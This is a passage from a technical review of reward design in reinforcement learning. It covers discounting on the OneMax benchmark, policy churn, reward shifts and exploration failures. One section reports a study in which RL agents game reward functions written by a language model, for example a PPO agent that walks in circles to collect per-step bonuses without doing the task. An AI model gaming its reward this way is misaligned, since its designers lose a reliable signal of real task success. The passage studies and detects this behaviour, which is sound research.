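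Constant changes to an agent's policy can also be harmless. When a video game character is falling, the buttons may have no effect, and going up and then left may lead to the same place as going left and then up. Schaul and colleagues use the term "null space" for the set of policies that have the same value in every state. If this set is large, an agent can keep changing its policy without performing worse, as seems to happen in Pong.

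### Comparing with the best earlier policy

An agent may also alternate between the same policies. Suppose it switches between A and B, which differ in two of the five states. D is then 2 at every evaluation, so the agent seems to be trying something new each time. If the researcher saves only every second policy, D is 0 and the agent seems to have converged. Such cycles can arise when an approximate formula cannot represent the values of the policies it produces. Schaul and colleagues doubt that these cycles explain churn, because larger networks, which can represent more, churned more. But an agent trapped in a collection of poor policies, as the OneMax researchers describe, could cycle in this way.

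Comparing each new policy with the best one so far helps with both problems. In the five-state table, the distance D from the previous evaluation ends at 0, while D from evaluation 1 ends at 5. The agent has stopped changing, but its policy is now far from the one it had at evaluation 1. If an agent alternates between policies A and B, its distance from A is 0, 2, 0, 2, which shows the cycle.

A researcher should compare the scores of the current and saved policies as well as measure the distance between them. A change in many states is harmless if the current policy performs as well as the saved one. If it performs worse, the researcher can look for the cause in the states where the two differ. On OneMax, this could mean restoring the saved λ at one fitness level at a time and measuring how much runtime each change recovers. This would reveal the loss of λ = 8 at fitness 99 even though D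 is only 1.

Choosing the policy with the best noisy score tends to overstate how good that policy is. At n = 100, the runtime of the baseline policy has a standard deviation of 1.28n, so an average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 0.13n. If 250 saved policies were all equally good and their scores independent, the best score among them would still be about 0.36n better than the true value by luck. Every later policy would then look worse. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of their five leading policies 1,000 extra runs, which avoids most of this problem by cutting the standard error to about 0.04n.

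A researcher can also compare the saved and current policies on both runtime and discounted return. The OneMax researchers wanted short runtimes, but their agents were maximising a discounted return. If the saved policy has the better runtime but the current one has the higher discounted return, the reward or the discount factor favours the wrong policy. If the current policy is worse on both, the learner has lost a policy that was better even by its own objective. These returns are best measured from the states where the policies differ, because discounting means that the end of a long run barely affects the return measured from its start. The published OneMax curves show only runtimes, so we can't tell from them which of the two happened to DDQN.

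None of this helps identify an agent that never found a good policy. PPO with the original reward was never far from its best performance because even that was poor. Detecting this failure requires an outside standard, such as the square-root rule on OneMax or, in tasks with a clear goal, the share of attempts that succeed.

### Comparing return with task success

When a designer adds bonuses to a reward, the agent's return can rise without the agent getting any better at the task. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, built an automatic check for this. They had a language model write reward functions for PPO agents, mostly in small grid worlds where the original reward comes only at the end. In one of these, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal.

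After a short 500-episode training run, a program compares the mean return, including any bonuses, with the success rate. If the return is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 20 per cent, it warns that the agent may be collecting bonuses without doing the task. If the return is below 0.1 and the success rate is below 10 per cent, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. The language model then receives its old code, the results and any warnings, and writes a new version. This happens up to three times before a final training run of 3,000 episodes.

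The check is mainly meant to catch what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, in which small rewards on every step add up until they outweigh the reward for finishing. One function for DoorKey-8×8 gave a reward of 0.02 for each step forward, so 26 steps forward were enough to push the return above the warning threshold. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

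But a high return with little success can also mean that the agent has learned only part of the task so far. Suppose a reward function gives 0.5 once for picking up the key and 0.5 once for opening the door. An agent that has just learned to do both gets a return of 1.0 with no successes, which triggers the warning even though it has learned two of the three steps.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the harm from such false alarms by removing one rule at a time. In another task, KeyCorridor, removing the warning about high return and low success raised the final success rate from 71 to 100 per cent. They take this as evidence of false alarms, but they used only three training runs per condition. When they removed a third rule, for agents that stop improving, success fell from 71 to 18 per cent, even though that rule needs more than 1,000 episodes of data and could not have been triggered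 in a 500-episode test. Chance alone can therefore move these averages by more than 50 points, so the 29-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of the warning.

The thresholds are open to similar doubts. Raising the return threshold from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average success on DoorKey-8×8 from 80 to 99 per cent but lowered it on KeyCorridor from 74 to 48 per cent. These averages come from at most five runs per setting, and the results varied widely. Lengthening the test runs from 500 to 800 episodes looked more helpful. All three KeyCorridor runs reached 100 per cent with 800 episodes, compared with an average of 40 per cent with 500.

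The check failed in simulated running and hopping tasks, which have no defined success. The program always recorded a success rate of zero, while the return on the running task was around 2,000, so it warned of reward hacking in every round. The language model responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that warns when the return in the second half of the test run is more than 10 per cent lower than in the first. This ended the false alarms but did not reliably improve the agents. On the hopping task, 1,600 episodes with the standard reward gave a return of 882, while the original procedure gave 525 over the same total number of episodes.

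### Did the warnings improve the rewards?

In the grid worlds, the full procedure produced some large gains. On DoorKey-8×8, PPO succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes without added rewards, 58.3 per cent with the language model's first attempt and 97.6 per cent after revision, averaged over ten runs. Extra training does not explain this, since PPO without added rewards reached only 4.7 per cent with the same total number of episodes. On LavaGap, a task with a dangerous obstacle, however, the agent succeeded more often without added rewards (64.4 per cent) than with the revised ones (54.4 per cent).

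It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from diagnosing the agent, because the prompt for revisions also contained general advice, such as not to give a bonus on every step. On DoorKey-8×8, success fell to 87.6 per cent when the researchers kept the advice but removed the specific warnings, and to 68.6 per cent when they removed both. On KeyCorridor, success was 86.7 per cent with the full procedure, 70.7 per cent with the advice alone and 11.5 per cent with neither. Much of the benefit on KeyCorridor came from advice that would have been the same for any agent. On both tasks, the difference between the advice alone and the full procedure could be due to chance.

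In one worked example, a DoorKey-8×8 run, the first reward function gave a small bonus for every step the agent held the key, and the agent succeeded 29 per cent of the time. The language model removed the bonus, and the success rate rose to 67 per cent, then 78, then 99. By the published thresholds, the results at 29 per cent should not have triggered any of the warnings, so the language model probably corrected the mistake using the general advice and the raw results.

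Wang and colleagues then ran a stricter comparison. They gave the language model the general advice and a full description of the task from the start, and compared its first reward function with the revised version. They did this with three language models on two tasks, with ten pairs of training runs each.

| Language model and task | First attempt, success % | After revision, success % | Difference (95% interval) |
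|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey-8×8 | 79.2 | 94.6 | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5, DoorKey-8×8 | 91.1 | 99.9 | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey-8×8 | 99.5 | 99.6 | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

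Making six comparisons raises the chance that at least one difference appears significant by luck, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each. After the correction, none of the six differences was statistically significant. Revision may still help, because ten pairs are enough to detect only large and consistent effects, and several first attempts left little room for improvement. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, revision helped in four pairs and made no difference in the other six. With only four pairs that differ, the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 even without the correction.

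Revising reward functions without diagnostic warnings worked about as well as revising them with warnings. In a further experiment, Haiku 4.5 wrote two reward functions, revised the more successful one twice using only the raw results, and kept the best of them all. This method reached 98.4 per cent success on DoorKey-8×8 and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6 and 46.5 per cent for revision guided by warnings. Both methods used the same number of training episodes and at most four requests to the language model. Neither difference was statistically clear.

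## Costs per step and discounting: when a poor policy looks best

The OneMax learning curves do not show whether DDQN forgot its good policies or replaced them with ones that scored better under discounting. A short calculation strongly supports the second explanation. At n = 100 and γ = 0.99, the best policy under the original reward is to choose λ = 1 at every fitness level, which is the poor policy the agents kept ending up with.

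### The effective horizon

A reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value, and the weights of all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. The weights fade gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its value, but one 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.004 per cent. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) points out that many simulated robot tasks use this discount factor even though the final score is summed over 1,000 steps. Designers tolerate the mismatch because training without discounting tends to be unstable, a problem that *Challenges to Solving Combinatorially Hard Long-Horizon Deep RL Tasks* (2022) also describes.

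If an agent receives a penalty c on every step forever, the discounted total is c/(1 − γ), or 100c at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, the total would be infinite. Because discounting keeps the total finite, an agent may do better by receiving a small penalty indefinitely than by receiving a large one for a short time.

### The last bit on OneMax

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that a round uses about 2λ evaluations. By that estimate, λ = 1 uses at most 2 evaluations per step, and its discounted total can never exceed 200, however long the search lasts. With λ = 8, each step uses about 16 evaluations, and the discounted total passes 200 after 14 steps, so a policy that makes slow progress can have a lower total than one that finishes the search.

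This arithmetic is rough. A round with λ = 1 actually uses one evaluation, so the ceiling is 100, and a round with λ = 8 uses about 13. The sums also leave out the reward for gaining fitness, which is small at this stage. The most serious simplification is that they assume both searches continue even after succeeding. When one bit is still wrong at n = 100, a search with λ = 8 has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing within those 14 rounds.

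The exact comparison is not much harder. Suppose a round costs c on average and fixes the last bit with probability p, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. Otherwise the agent is back where it started, one step later. The return V from this state then satisfies V = p − c + γ(1 − p)V, so

V = (p − c) / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

For λ = 1, c is 1 and p is about 0.006. For λ = 8, c is about 13 and p about 0.15.

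| γ | Return with λ = 1 | Return with λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | −63 | −81 |
| 0.995 | −92 | −83 |
| 1 | −170 | −86 |

Without discounting, λ = 8 is far better than λ = 1. At γ = 0.99, λ = 1 is better than λ = 8 and the five other values the agent can choose. By the same check, λ = 1 is also best at every lower fitness level. An agent that learned perfectly would therefore use λ = 1 throughout and need about 6.8n evaluations, whereas the near-optimal policy needs 5.3n.

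The order changes at a γ of about 0.994 for the last bit. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such a threshold exists below 1 whenever every episode has a limited length and there are finitely many policies to choose from. For any γ above the threshold, the best discounted policy is also best without discounting. The proof doesn't establish how close to 1 the threshold is, and on OneMax it moves closer as the strings get longer, because the last bit takes longer to find.

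Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that raising γ can fail altogether when an agent can return to earlier states. In their example, for every γ below 1, the best discounted policy goes round a loop forever, losing a little reward each time, instead of accepting a reward of −1 to leave. However, they set one of the rewards in the loop equal to γ, so the reward function changes whenever γ does. If that reward stayed at 0.99, the best policy would be to leave for any γ above about 0.997.

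Their alternative to raising γ is to change the value of the final state. On OneMax, a bonus of a little over 30 for reaching the solution would make λ = 8 the better choice for the last bit even at γ = 0.99. Every completed run would receive the bonus once, so it would not change the undiscounted ranking of policies that finish.

### What happened when the discount factor rose

Nguyen and colleagues suspected the horizon because DDQN did worse on longer problems. Under the rounded square-root rule, an episode lasts about 67 rounds at n = 50 and 150 at n = 100, which is well past a horizon of 100. They trained DDQN with five discount factors and changed nothing else. The table gives the expected runtime of the best policy, divided by n.

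| γ | Effective horizon | Original reward, n = 100 | Reward divided by n, n = 100 | Original reward, n = 300 | Reward divided by n, n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.708 | 6.706 | 8.210 | 7.916 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.437 | 5.836 | 8.615 | 6.165 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 5.856 | 5.762 | 7.201 | 6.799 |
| 0.9998 | 5,000 | 5.505 | 5.397 | 6.132 | 6.180 |
| 1 | No limit | 5.499 | 5.402 | 6.030 | 6.097 |

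With the original reward at n = 100, the runtime fell from 6.437n at γ = 0.99 to 5.499n at γ = 1, which is better than the square-root rule's 5.826n. The result at γ = 0.995 also fits the calculation. The best discounted policy there uses λ = 1 until only one bit is wrong, then switches to λ = 8. It needs about 5.96n evaluations, close to the 5.86n that DDQN's best policy needed.

The one exception to the pattern is the runtime with the scaled reward at n = 300, which is 6.165n at γ = 0.99 but higher at γ = 0.995. The earlier paper's figure of about 6.93n would make the column fall steadily, which adds to the suspicion that 6.165n was a fluke or an error.

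These are again the best policies from each setting, so they give little indication of how long the agent kept them. The researchers also measured the area between the learning curve and the baseline, where a smaller area means better overall performance during training. With the original reward, removing discounting cut this area from 4.32 to 0.99 at n = 100 but only from 6.51 to 4.33 at n = 300, where most of the policies during training were still poor.

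The remedy also became less effective as the problems grew. In longer training runs with γ = 1 and the original reward, DDQN needed 6.24n evaluations at n = 500, fewer than the rounded rule's 6.54n. At n = 2,000 it needed 7.19n, more than the rule's 6.82n.

### Too little exploration, or the wrong objective?

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* attributed the failures to a lack of exploration. Nguyen and colleagues kept that explanation and added a second, the planning horizon, which leads to different predictions.

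If the agent's only problem is too little experience of large λ, taking more random actions (raising ε) should help at any discount factor γ. Raising γ alone should do little, because it does not directly give the agent more varied experience.

If discounting causes the poor policy, more experience at γ = 0.99 should not eventually fix it, because more accurate estimates only strengthen the agent's preference for λ = 1. Dividing the reward by n should not change the final policy either, because it doesn't change which policy is best. The agent might find good policies during training, while its estimates are still wrong, and then lose them with further training.

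The results mostly fit the second account. Raising γ stopped DDQN's decline, but raising ε did not. With the scaled reward and γ = 0.99, both DDQN and PPO got worse after a promising start. The worsening runtime looks like damage to a good policy, but successful learning under the discounted objective would produce the same pattern.

Raising γ is an imperfect test, though, because it may also make the agent explore more. It makes the true Q-values much more negative, while a new network's estimates start near zero, so untried actions may look attractive for longer. The improvement from subtracting a constant doesn't decide between the two accounts either, because in a task whose episodes end, a constant shift can change both which policy is best and how the agent explores. The calculation for the last bit avoids these problems because it involves no learning. It shows that λ = 1 would be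 the right answer to the problem the agents were given at n = 100, even if exploration also affected how they reached it.

### PPO without discounting

With γ = 1, λ = 1 is no longer the best policy for the last bit, so an agent that still settles on it has failed to learn. PPO largely failed in this way. With the original reward at n = 100, its best policy needed 6.64n evaluations at γ = 1, compared with 6.67n at γ = 0.99. The best result for values of γ between these was 6.26n, at γ = 0.995, which was still worse than the baseline.

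PPO with the scaled reward improved more, from 6.40n to 5.97n at n = 100, nearly as good as the baseline's 5.93n. At n = 300 it got slightly worse, from 8.04n to 8.19n. Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement in the learning curves at higher discount factors, so the better figures at n = 100 probably come from good policies that did not last.

They attribute the problem to noise. PPO adjusts its action probabilities using returns from sampled episodes, and without discounting, every random event in a long episode affects the return at full weight. They ran the rounded square-root rule thousands of times and compared returns from episodes of equal length. At γ = 0.99 the variance of the returns stayed around 20, but at γ = 1 it rose steeply with episode length. DDQN is less affected because it learns from one-step targets.

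However, PPO still failed after two attempts to reduce the noise. One lowered a setting so that PPO relied more on the critic's estimates and less on sampled returns. The other gave the critic an extra output to track the variance, a method that other researchers had developed for planning delivery routes. High variance may well be part of the problem, but these experiments do not show that it is the only cause.

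### Skiing: putting off a penalty

The Atari game *Skiing* has a similar conflict. The player loses a little reward on every step until the end of the slope, but reaching the end brings a five-second penalty for each missed gate. According to *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (2021), a near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, a random one about 1,300 and a very slow one about 4,500.

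At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away counts for only 0.7 per cent of its value, so an agent at the top of the slope has almost no reason to steer through the gates. Going slowly delays the penalty and reduces its weight further, so the agent needs an even higher γ to connect early mistakes with the final penalty.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, found that an existing agent could beat the human benchmark on *Skiing* with a discount factor of γ = 0.9999, but that this setting made training very unstable across the full set of Atari games. Their agent, Agent57, therefore chooses among discount factors between 0.99 and 0.9999 during training, based on the undiscounted score each one produces. It passed the human benchmark on all 57 games. *Skiing* was the last, after 78 billion frames.

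*Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* reports a higher score than Agent57 on *Skiing*, with less than 0.1 per cent of the computation. Its learning method was designed to stay stable at high values of the discount factor γ, which was set to about 0.9998. The researchers had tuned γ for this one game, so the comparison overstates the newer agent's advantage.

### Ending early and staying alive

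In OneMax, the agent stops receiving negative rewards only when it solves the problem or reaches the training cutoff. In other tasks, the agent can end the episode without solving the problem. Most training programs assign zero value to everything after an episode ends, so if every step has a negative reward, the agent does best to end the episode quickly. For example, a robot that can end its episode by falling over does best to fall immediately. If every step has a positive reward, the agent does best to keep the episode going, even if it never completes the task.

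In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues traced both behaviours to a common way of training agents to imitate an expert. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent receives more reward the more its actions resemble the expert's. One popular formula for this reward can never be negative, and another can never be positive.

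Their example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An imitator could instead go from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The positive formula gives a reward of about 0.30 for moving from 1 to 2, 0.48 for moving from 2 to the goal and roughly zero for moving back. At γ = 0.99, the detour has a higher return than the expert's route, 1.06 compared with 0.77, because the agent collects the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice.

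Unlike in OneMax, lowering the discount factor γ would help here. The direct route has the higher return once γ drops below about 0.73, because delay then reduces the value of the final reward more. You can't tell whether it is safer to raise or lower γ without knowing whether the steps along the way add or subtract reward.

A third formula can give rewards of either sign, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions. Agents therefore still often learn to end the episode early. To fix this, Kostrikov and colleagues stopped assuming that the end is worth zero. They added a marker for the state after the end of an episode and let the discriminator learn a reward for it from the expert's examples. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that when an episode can end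 in success or in failure, an agent trained this way may learn that ending is good without learning which ending the expert wanted.

*DERAIL* (2020) includes a simple pair of tests that expose this kind of bias. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or leave early. Every step earns +1 in one test and −1 in the other. A method biased toward ending episodes early does well when steps earn −1 and badly when they earn +1, and a method biased toward long episodes does the reverse. Running only one test could therefore make a biased method look good.

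### Agents that learn to do nothing

Continuous Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. *GEP-PG* (2018) describes a reward of 100 for reaching the top and a penalty of 0.1a² on each step, where a is the force the car applies, between −1 and 1. Standing still incurs no penalty, so until the car first reaches the top, every experience teaches the agent that less force is better.

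Even with discounting, a policy that reaches the top quickly has a higher return than doing nothing. Suppose the car gets there after 100 steps at full force. At γ = 0.99, the reward is worth about 37 at the start, and the discounted penalties for force total about 6. But an attempt that takes more than about 240 steps at full force has a lower discounted return than standing still, so the agent does not always learn to try again after an early success.

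*GEP-PG* compared a standard actor-critic agent, DDPG, with a method that ignores the reward while exploring and aims for a wide variety of outcomes, defined by how far the car travels and how much energy it spends. DDPG reached the top within 50,000 steps in 22 per cent of trials when it added noise to its actions, and in 42 per cent when it added noise to its network's weights. The other method reached the top in fewer than 4,000 steps on average, often while its policies were still essentially random. The top is therefore easy to reach by chance, and the cost of force leads the learner away from it.

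*PC-PG* (2020) reports that PPO also learned to do nothing on this task. A novelty bonus helped in only some runs. The paper's own method, which builds a collection of policies that together cover more and more of the task, found a good policy in all five runs. Making the agent more random is less reliable. In *MAP Propagation Algorithm* (2020), neither noisier actions nor an entropy bonus freed the standard agents once they were stuck.

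At least in a small task, one can separate this kind of failure from the OneMax kind by computing the best policy for the reward as written. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026) did this for a grid world in which a pit near the start gives a reward of 5. The agent ended up in the pit in all ten runs, even though the pit was worth only about 4.0 from the start and the best route to the goal was worth 6.38. The reward therefore favored the goal, but falling into the pit ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal.

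The Atari game *Pitfall* presents the same difficulty on a much larger scale. *Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) counts 32 positive rewards spread over 255 rooms, with many small penalties in between. Agents learned to stand still or pace near the start, and earlier algorithms scored no higher than zero unless they had human demonstrations or were tested without randomness. The paper gives the practical example of a rescue robot that loses reward for damaging itself. It may learn not to search, because it will usually suffer damage long before it finds a survivor.

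The Go-Explore algorithm keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them without taking random actions on the way, and explores from there. Penalties along the route therefore don't stop it from going back. It averaged 59,494 points on *Pitfall*, a little over half the maximum of 112,000. However, it had the advantage of receiving the character's position and room number during exploration and being able to restore the game to an earlier moment.

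*Never Give Up* (2020) was the first method to score above zero on *Pitfall* without demonstrations, hand-crafted features or control over the game's state. It rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations, both within an episode and across training. Agent57 built on it and passed the game's human benchmark. A later version of Go-Explore, in *First return, then explore* (2020), learned a policy for returning to earlier places instead of restoring the game. It averaged 20,093 points but still relied on knowledge of positions and rooms.

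## Adding a constant to rewards, rescaling them, and noise

Subtracting the same number from every reward adds a penalty per step to any task. This has a large effect on which policy is best in some tasks and none in others. On OneMax, the subtraction stopped DDQN from getting stuck, and there are two competing explanations for this.

### When the best policy stays the same

In a task that never ends, replacing every reward r with kr + b, where k is positive, doesn't change the best policy. Each optimal Q-value becomes kQ + b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, k = 2 and b = −3, Q-values of 10 and 12 become −280 and −276, so the second action is still better.

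This works because the agent receives the constant equally often whatever it does. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the general condition: adding a constant preserves the best policies if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that never end meet this condition, and so do tasks with a fixed number of steps. But if the agent can influence when the episode ends, and T steps remain, the constant adds

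b + γb + … + γᵀ⁻¹b = b(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

or simply bT without discounting. A negative b therefore also rewards the agent for finishing sooner, and a positive b rewards it for carrying on. (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes a similar failure for potential-based bonuses when episodes end.)

A change in the objective can be harmless. In a maze where the only reward is +1 at the goal and only the goal ends the episode, the best policy reaches the goal as early as possible, and subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change that. But adding even a small constant can make it better to avoid the goal. At γ = 0.99, adding 0.011 to every reward has this effect, because collecting 0.011 forever is worth 1.1, more than the agent can get by reaching the goal.

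The constant also causes problems when researchers learn a reward function from people's choices between pairs of clips. If both clips have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step changes both totals equally, so the choices don't determine the constant. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests this may be one reason researchers often force all episodes to have the same length.

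### A shift as a different starting estimate

A neural network's Q-values usually start near zero. In a task that never ends, subtracting 3 from every reward at γ = 0.99 lowers all the true values by 300 but doesn't change these starting estimates, so every action looks far too good at first. When the agent tries an action, that action's estimate falls, and one it has tried less often becomes the greedy choice. Adding a positive constant makes the starting estimates too low, so the first action the agent tries soon looks better than the others, and a greedy agent keeps repeating it.

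Sun and colleagues show that adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and adding −b/(1 − γ) to every starting value estimate. High starting estimates are called optimistic and low ones pessimistic.

Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, had already used a downward shift for this purpose. Their agent divides all rewards by the size of the first non-zero reward it receives, then subtracts 1 − γ from each. The discounted subtractions add up to 1, so a starting estimate of zero amounts to expecting one reward the size of that first one. This sped up learning in the Atari game *Freeway*, where a chicken has to cross a busy road before scoring. In *Private Eye*, which has penalties as well as rewards, the optimistic agent took much longer to learn that a bad situation was bad.

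Sun and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah that received a reward of +1 only when it moved forward far enough. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward made it learn faster, and adding 0.5 made it learn more slowly. They also tested two robot-arm tasks in which the usual reward is −1 until the arm reaches its goal and 0 once it is there. Adding 1 to these rewards slowed learning drastically. Episodes in these tasks last a fixed number of steps, so the shift cannot have changed which policy was best. This is good evidence that a shift affects learning itself, although the researchers used only eight runs for the cheetah and four for the arms.

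Their result for a simulated humanoid is harder to interpret, because each episode ends when the humanoid falls. Subtracting 5 from every reward removed most of the incentive to stay upright, yet improved the final score by about 60 per cent.

On a set of small exploration tasks, reward shifts between −1 and −2.5 helped substantially, but much larger negative shifts made the agent too optimistic, and it used too much of its limited training exploring.

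The same reasoning explains why novelty bonuses can hurt Q-learners' performance. Random Network Distillation gives the agent a bonus for situations that a second network cannot yet predict. Early in training the bonus is high everywhere, so it acts as a positive shift. On Sun and colleagues' exploration tasks, DQN did worse with this bonus than without it, but better once they subtracted a constant that kept the bonus negative. Pessimism can help when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because the agent can't test whether an action that looks good really is. Adding a positive constant, 8 in most tasks, improved two methods that learn this way.

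Shifting the rewards is exactly equivalent to changing the starting values only when the agent stores its estimates in a table. A neural network can learn the common offset early, which lowers its estimates for all actions, including the ones it hasn't tried. Sun and colleagues assume that the estimates for very unfamiliar situations stay near zero, which may not hold in a small task.

### Shifting the OneMax reward

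Nguyen and colleagues trained DDQN on OneMax with six different shifts and γ = 0.99. The table shows the runtimes of the best policies, divided by n. The last two columns show the discounted return, calculated directly, from using λ = 1 or λ = 8 when one bit is still wrong at n = 100.

| Shift b | Runtime, n = 100 | Runtime, n = 300 | Last-bit return, λ = 1 | Last-bit return, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
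| +5 | 6.786 | 8.546 | 254 | −50 |
| +3 | 6.810 | 8.613 | 127 | −62 |
| +1 | 6.810 | 8.603 | 0.4 | −75 |
| 0 | 6.437 | 8.615 | −63 | −81 |
| −1 | 5.681 | 7.042 | −126 | −87 |
| −3 | 5.421 | 6.481 | −253 | −100 |
| −5 | 5.520 | 6.118 | −380 | −113 |

With positive shifts, DDQN did about as badly as a policy that always uses λ = 1. At n = 100, a shift of −3 cut the runtime from 6.437n to 5.421n, close to the near-optimal 5.313n. With the best negative shift for each n, the good policies also lasted. Roughly nine in ten saved policies performed close to the baseline for n up to 200, and about half as many did at n = 300.

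The best shift depends on the problem size, so the researchers looked for a formula that would choose it automatically. Both of their formulas use the rewards from the 10,000 random steps that DDQN takes before training. *On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* uses the median reward m:

b = −0.2 |m|

The later paper by Nguyen and colleagues uses the mean reward R̄ and the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃:

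b = 0.0052 R̄ Q₁/Q₃

Nearly all OneMax rewards are negative, so the ratio of quartiles is positive and b is negative. The rewards spread out on larger problems, which increases both the ratio and the size of the shift. At n = 100, the formula gives about one-twelfth of the mean reward.

At n = 300, the first paper reports a runtime of 6.10n with the median formula and the second reports 5.99n with the quartile formula, both shorter than the baseline's 6.30n. The quartile formula also gave a shorter runtime at n = 2,000 (6.66n compared with 6.80n), but the median formula's was shorter at n = 500 (6.08n compared with 6.22n) and slightly shorter at n = 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues found learning generally steadier with the quartile formula. Dividing the reward by n as well brought no clear benefit.

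Neither formula is likely to work for tasks with sparse rewards. In a maze that gives a reward only at the goal, the median and both quartiles are usually zero. The first formula then gives no shift, and the second requires dividing zero by zero.

### More exploration, or a better objective?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to exploration. But OneMax episodes end when the algorithm finds the solution, so the shift also changed which policy was best. For the last bit, the return becomes

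V = (p − c + b) / (1 − γ(1 − p)),

where p is again the chance that a round succeeds and c its cost in evaluations. At γ = 0.99, λ = 8 overtakes λ = 1 once b falls below about −0.32. All three negative shifts are past that point, while the positive ones make λ = 1 even more attractive. With b = +3, an unsuccessful round at λ = 1 earns a reward of 2, so the agent gains by not finishing.

This change in the objective is enough to explain why positive shifts failed and negative ones helped at n = 100. Exploration is also a less convincing explanation on OneMax, because DDQN already has plenty of experience with every λ. But the experiments with fixed-length episodes show that optimism can help in other tasks, so both effects may contribute.

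An experiment could separate the effect of exploration from that of the changed objective by cancelling the incentive to finish early. Machado and colleagues foresaw this incentive and proposed offsetting it with a final penalty, given when an episode ends and equal to all the subtractions the agent would still have faced up to a maximum length. On OneMax with b = −3 and γ = 0.99, the equivalent is to treat the solved state as worth −300 instead of zero. Every policy's return then falls by exactly 300, so λ = 1 is again the best choice for the last bit, but the starting estimates are still optimistic. If DDQN still found fast policies and kept them, the likely reason would be exploration, whereas a return to λ = 1 would suggest that the changed objective was responsible.

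The reverse test would keep the original rewards and treat the solved state as worth +300. This ranks all policies exactly as the −3 shift does, but it doesn't make the starting estimates optimistic. If anything, they would be too low, so success would be strong evidence that the objective, rather than optimism, made the difference. Nguyen and colleagues report neither test.

### Why shifting works badly without discounting

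A negative shift and a discount factor of 1 each helped DDQN, but combining them did not. With the quartile formula at n = 100, raising γ from 0.99 to 1 increased the best policy's runtime from 5.44n to 5.63n. Performance over training as a whole worsened much more, with the area between the learning curve and the baseline growing from 0.34 to 4.26, almost as large as the 4.32 for the original reward at γ = 0.99.

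Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the Q-values were exploding, because b/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1. To check, they measured the size of the gradients, which determine how the network's weights change. At γ = 0.9 the gradients were normal. At 0.99 and above they rose sharply during the first 30,000 steps and then settled around 3,000. But 0.99 is where shifting works best, so large gradients alone can't explain the failure.

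The offset is also finite when episodes end. With b = −3 and no discounting, it is −3 times the number of rounds left. A run that uses λ = 1 throughout takes about 680 rounds at n = 100, so the offset is around −2,000, whereas at γ = 0.99 it can't go below −300. Without discounting, the network's initial value estimates are therefore much too optimistic, and correcting them could slow learning in the same way as the very large shifts in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

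The shift may also correct a problem that γ = 1 has already removed. In that case, a shift of −3 changes the aim from minimising evaluations to minimising evaluations plus three times the number of rounds, which favours larger populations. This does little harm for the last bit, where λ = 16 becomes the best choice and needs about 88 evaluations on average, compared with 87 for λ = 8. It can do more harm earlier in the search, where large populations waste more evaluations.

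Shifting the rewards and setting γ = 1 worked poorly together. This fits better with the idea that both correct the same fault, that discounting makes a slow search look better than it is, than with the idea that shifting fixes exploration and γ = 1 fixes the planning horizon. Two separate fixes might be expected to work better together than either does alone. Excessive optimism would also explain the poor result, so it doesn't establish that the two changes correct the same fault.

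### Large offsets in tasks that never end

In tasks that never end, adding a constant to the rewards can make the differences between states hard to learn. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states, A, B and C, visited in a cycle. The agent receives 3 for moving from A to B and nothing for the other moves, so its average reward is 1 per step. At γ = 0.8, the values of A and B are 6.15 and 3.93. At γ = 0.99, they are 101.01 and 98.99. The difference is about 2 in both cases, but at γ = 0.99 a 2 per cent error in one estimate can hide it.

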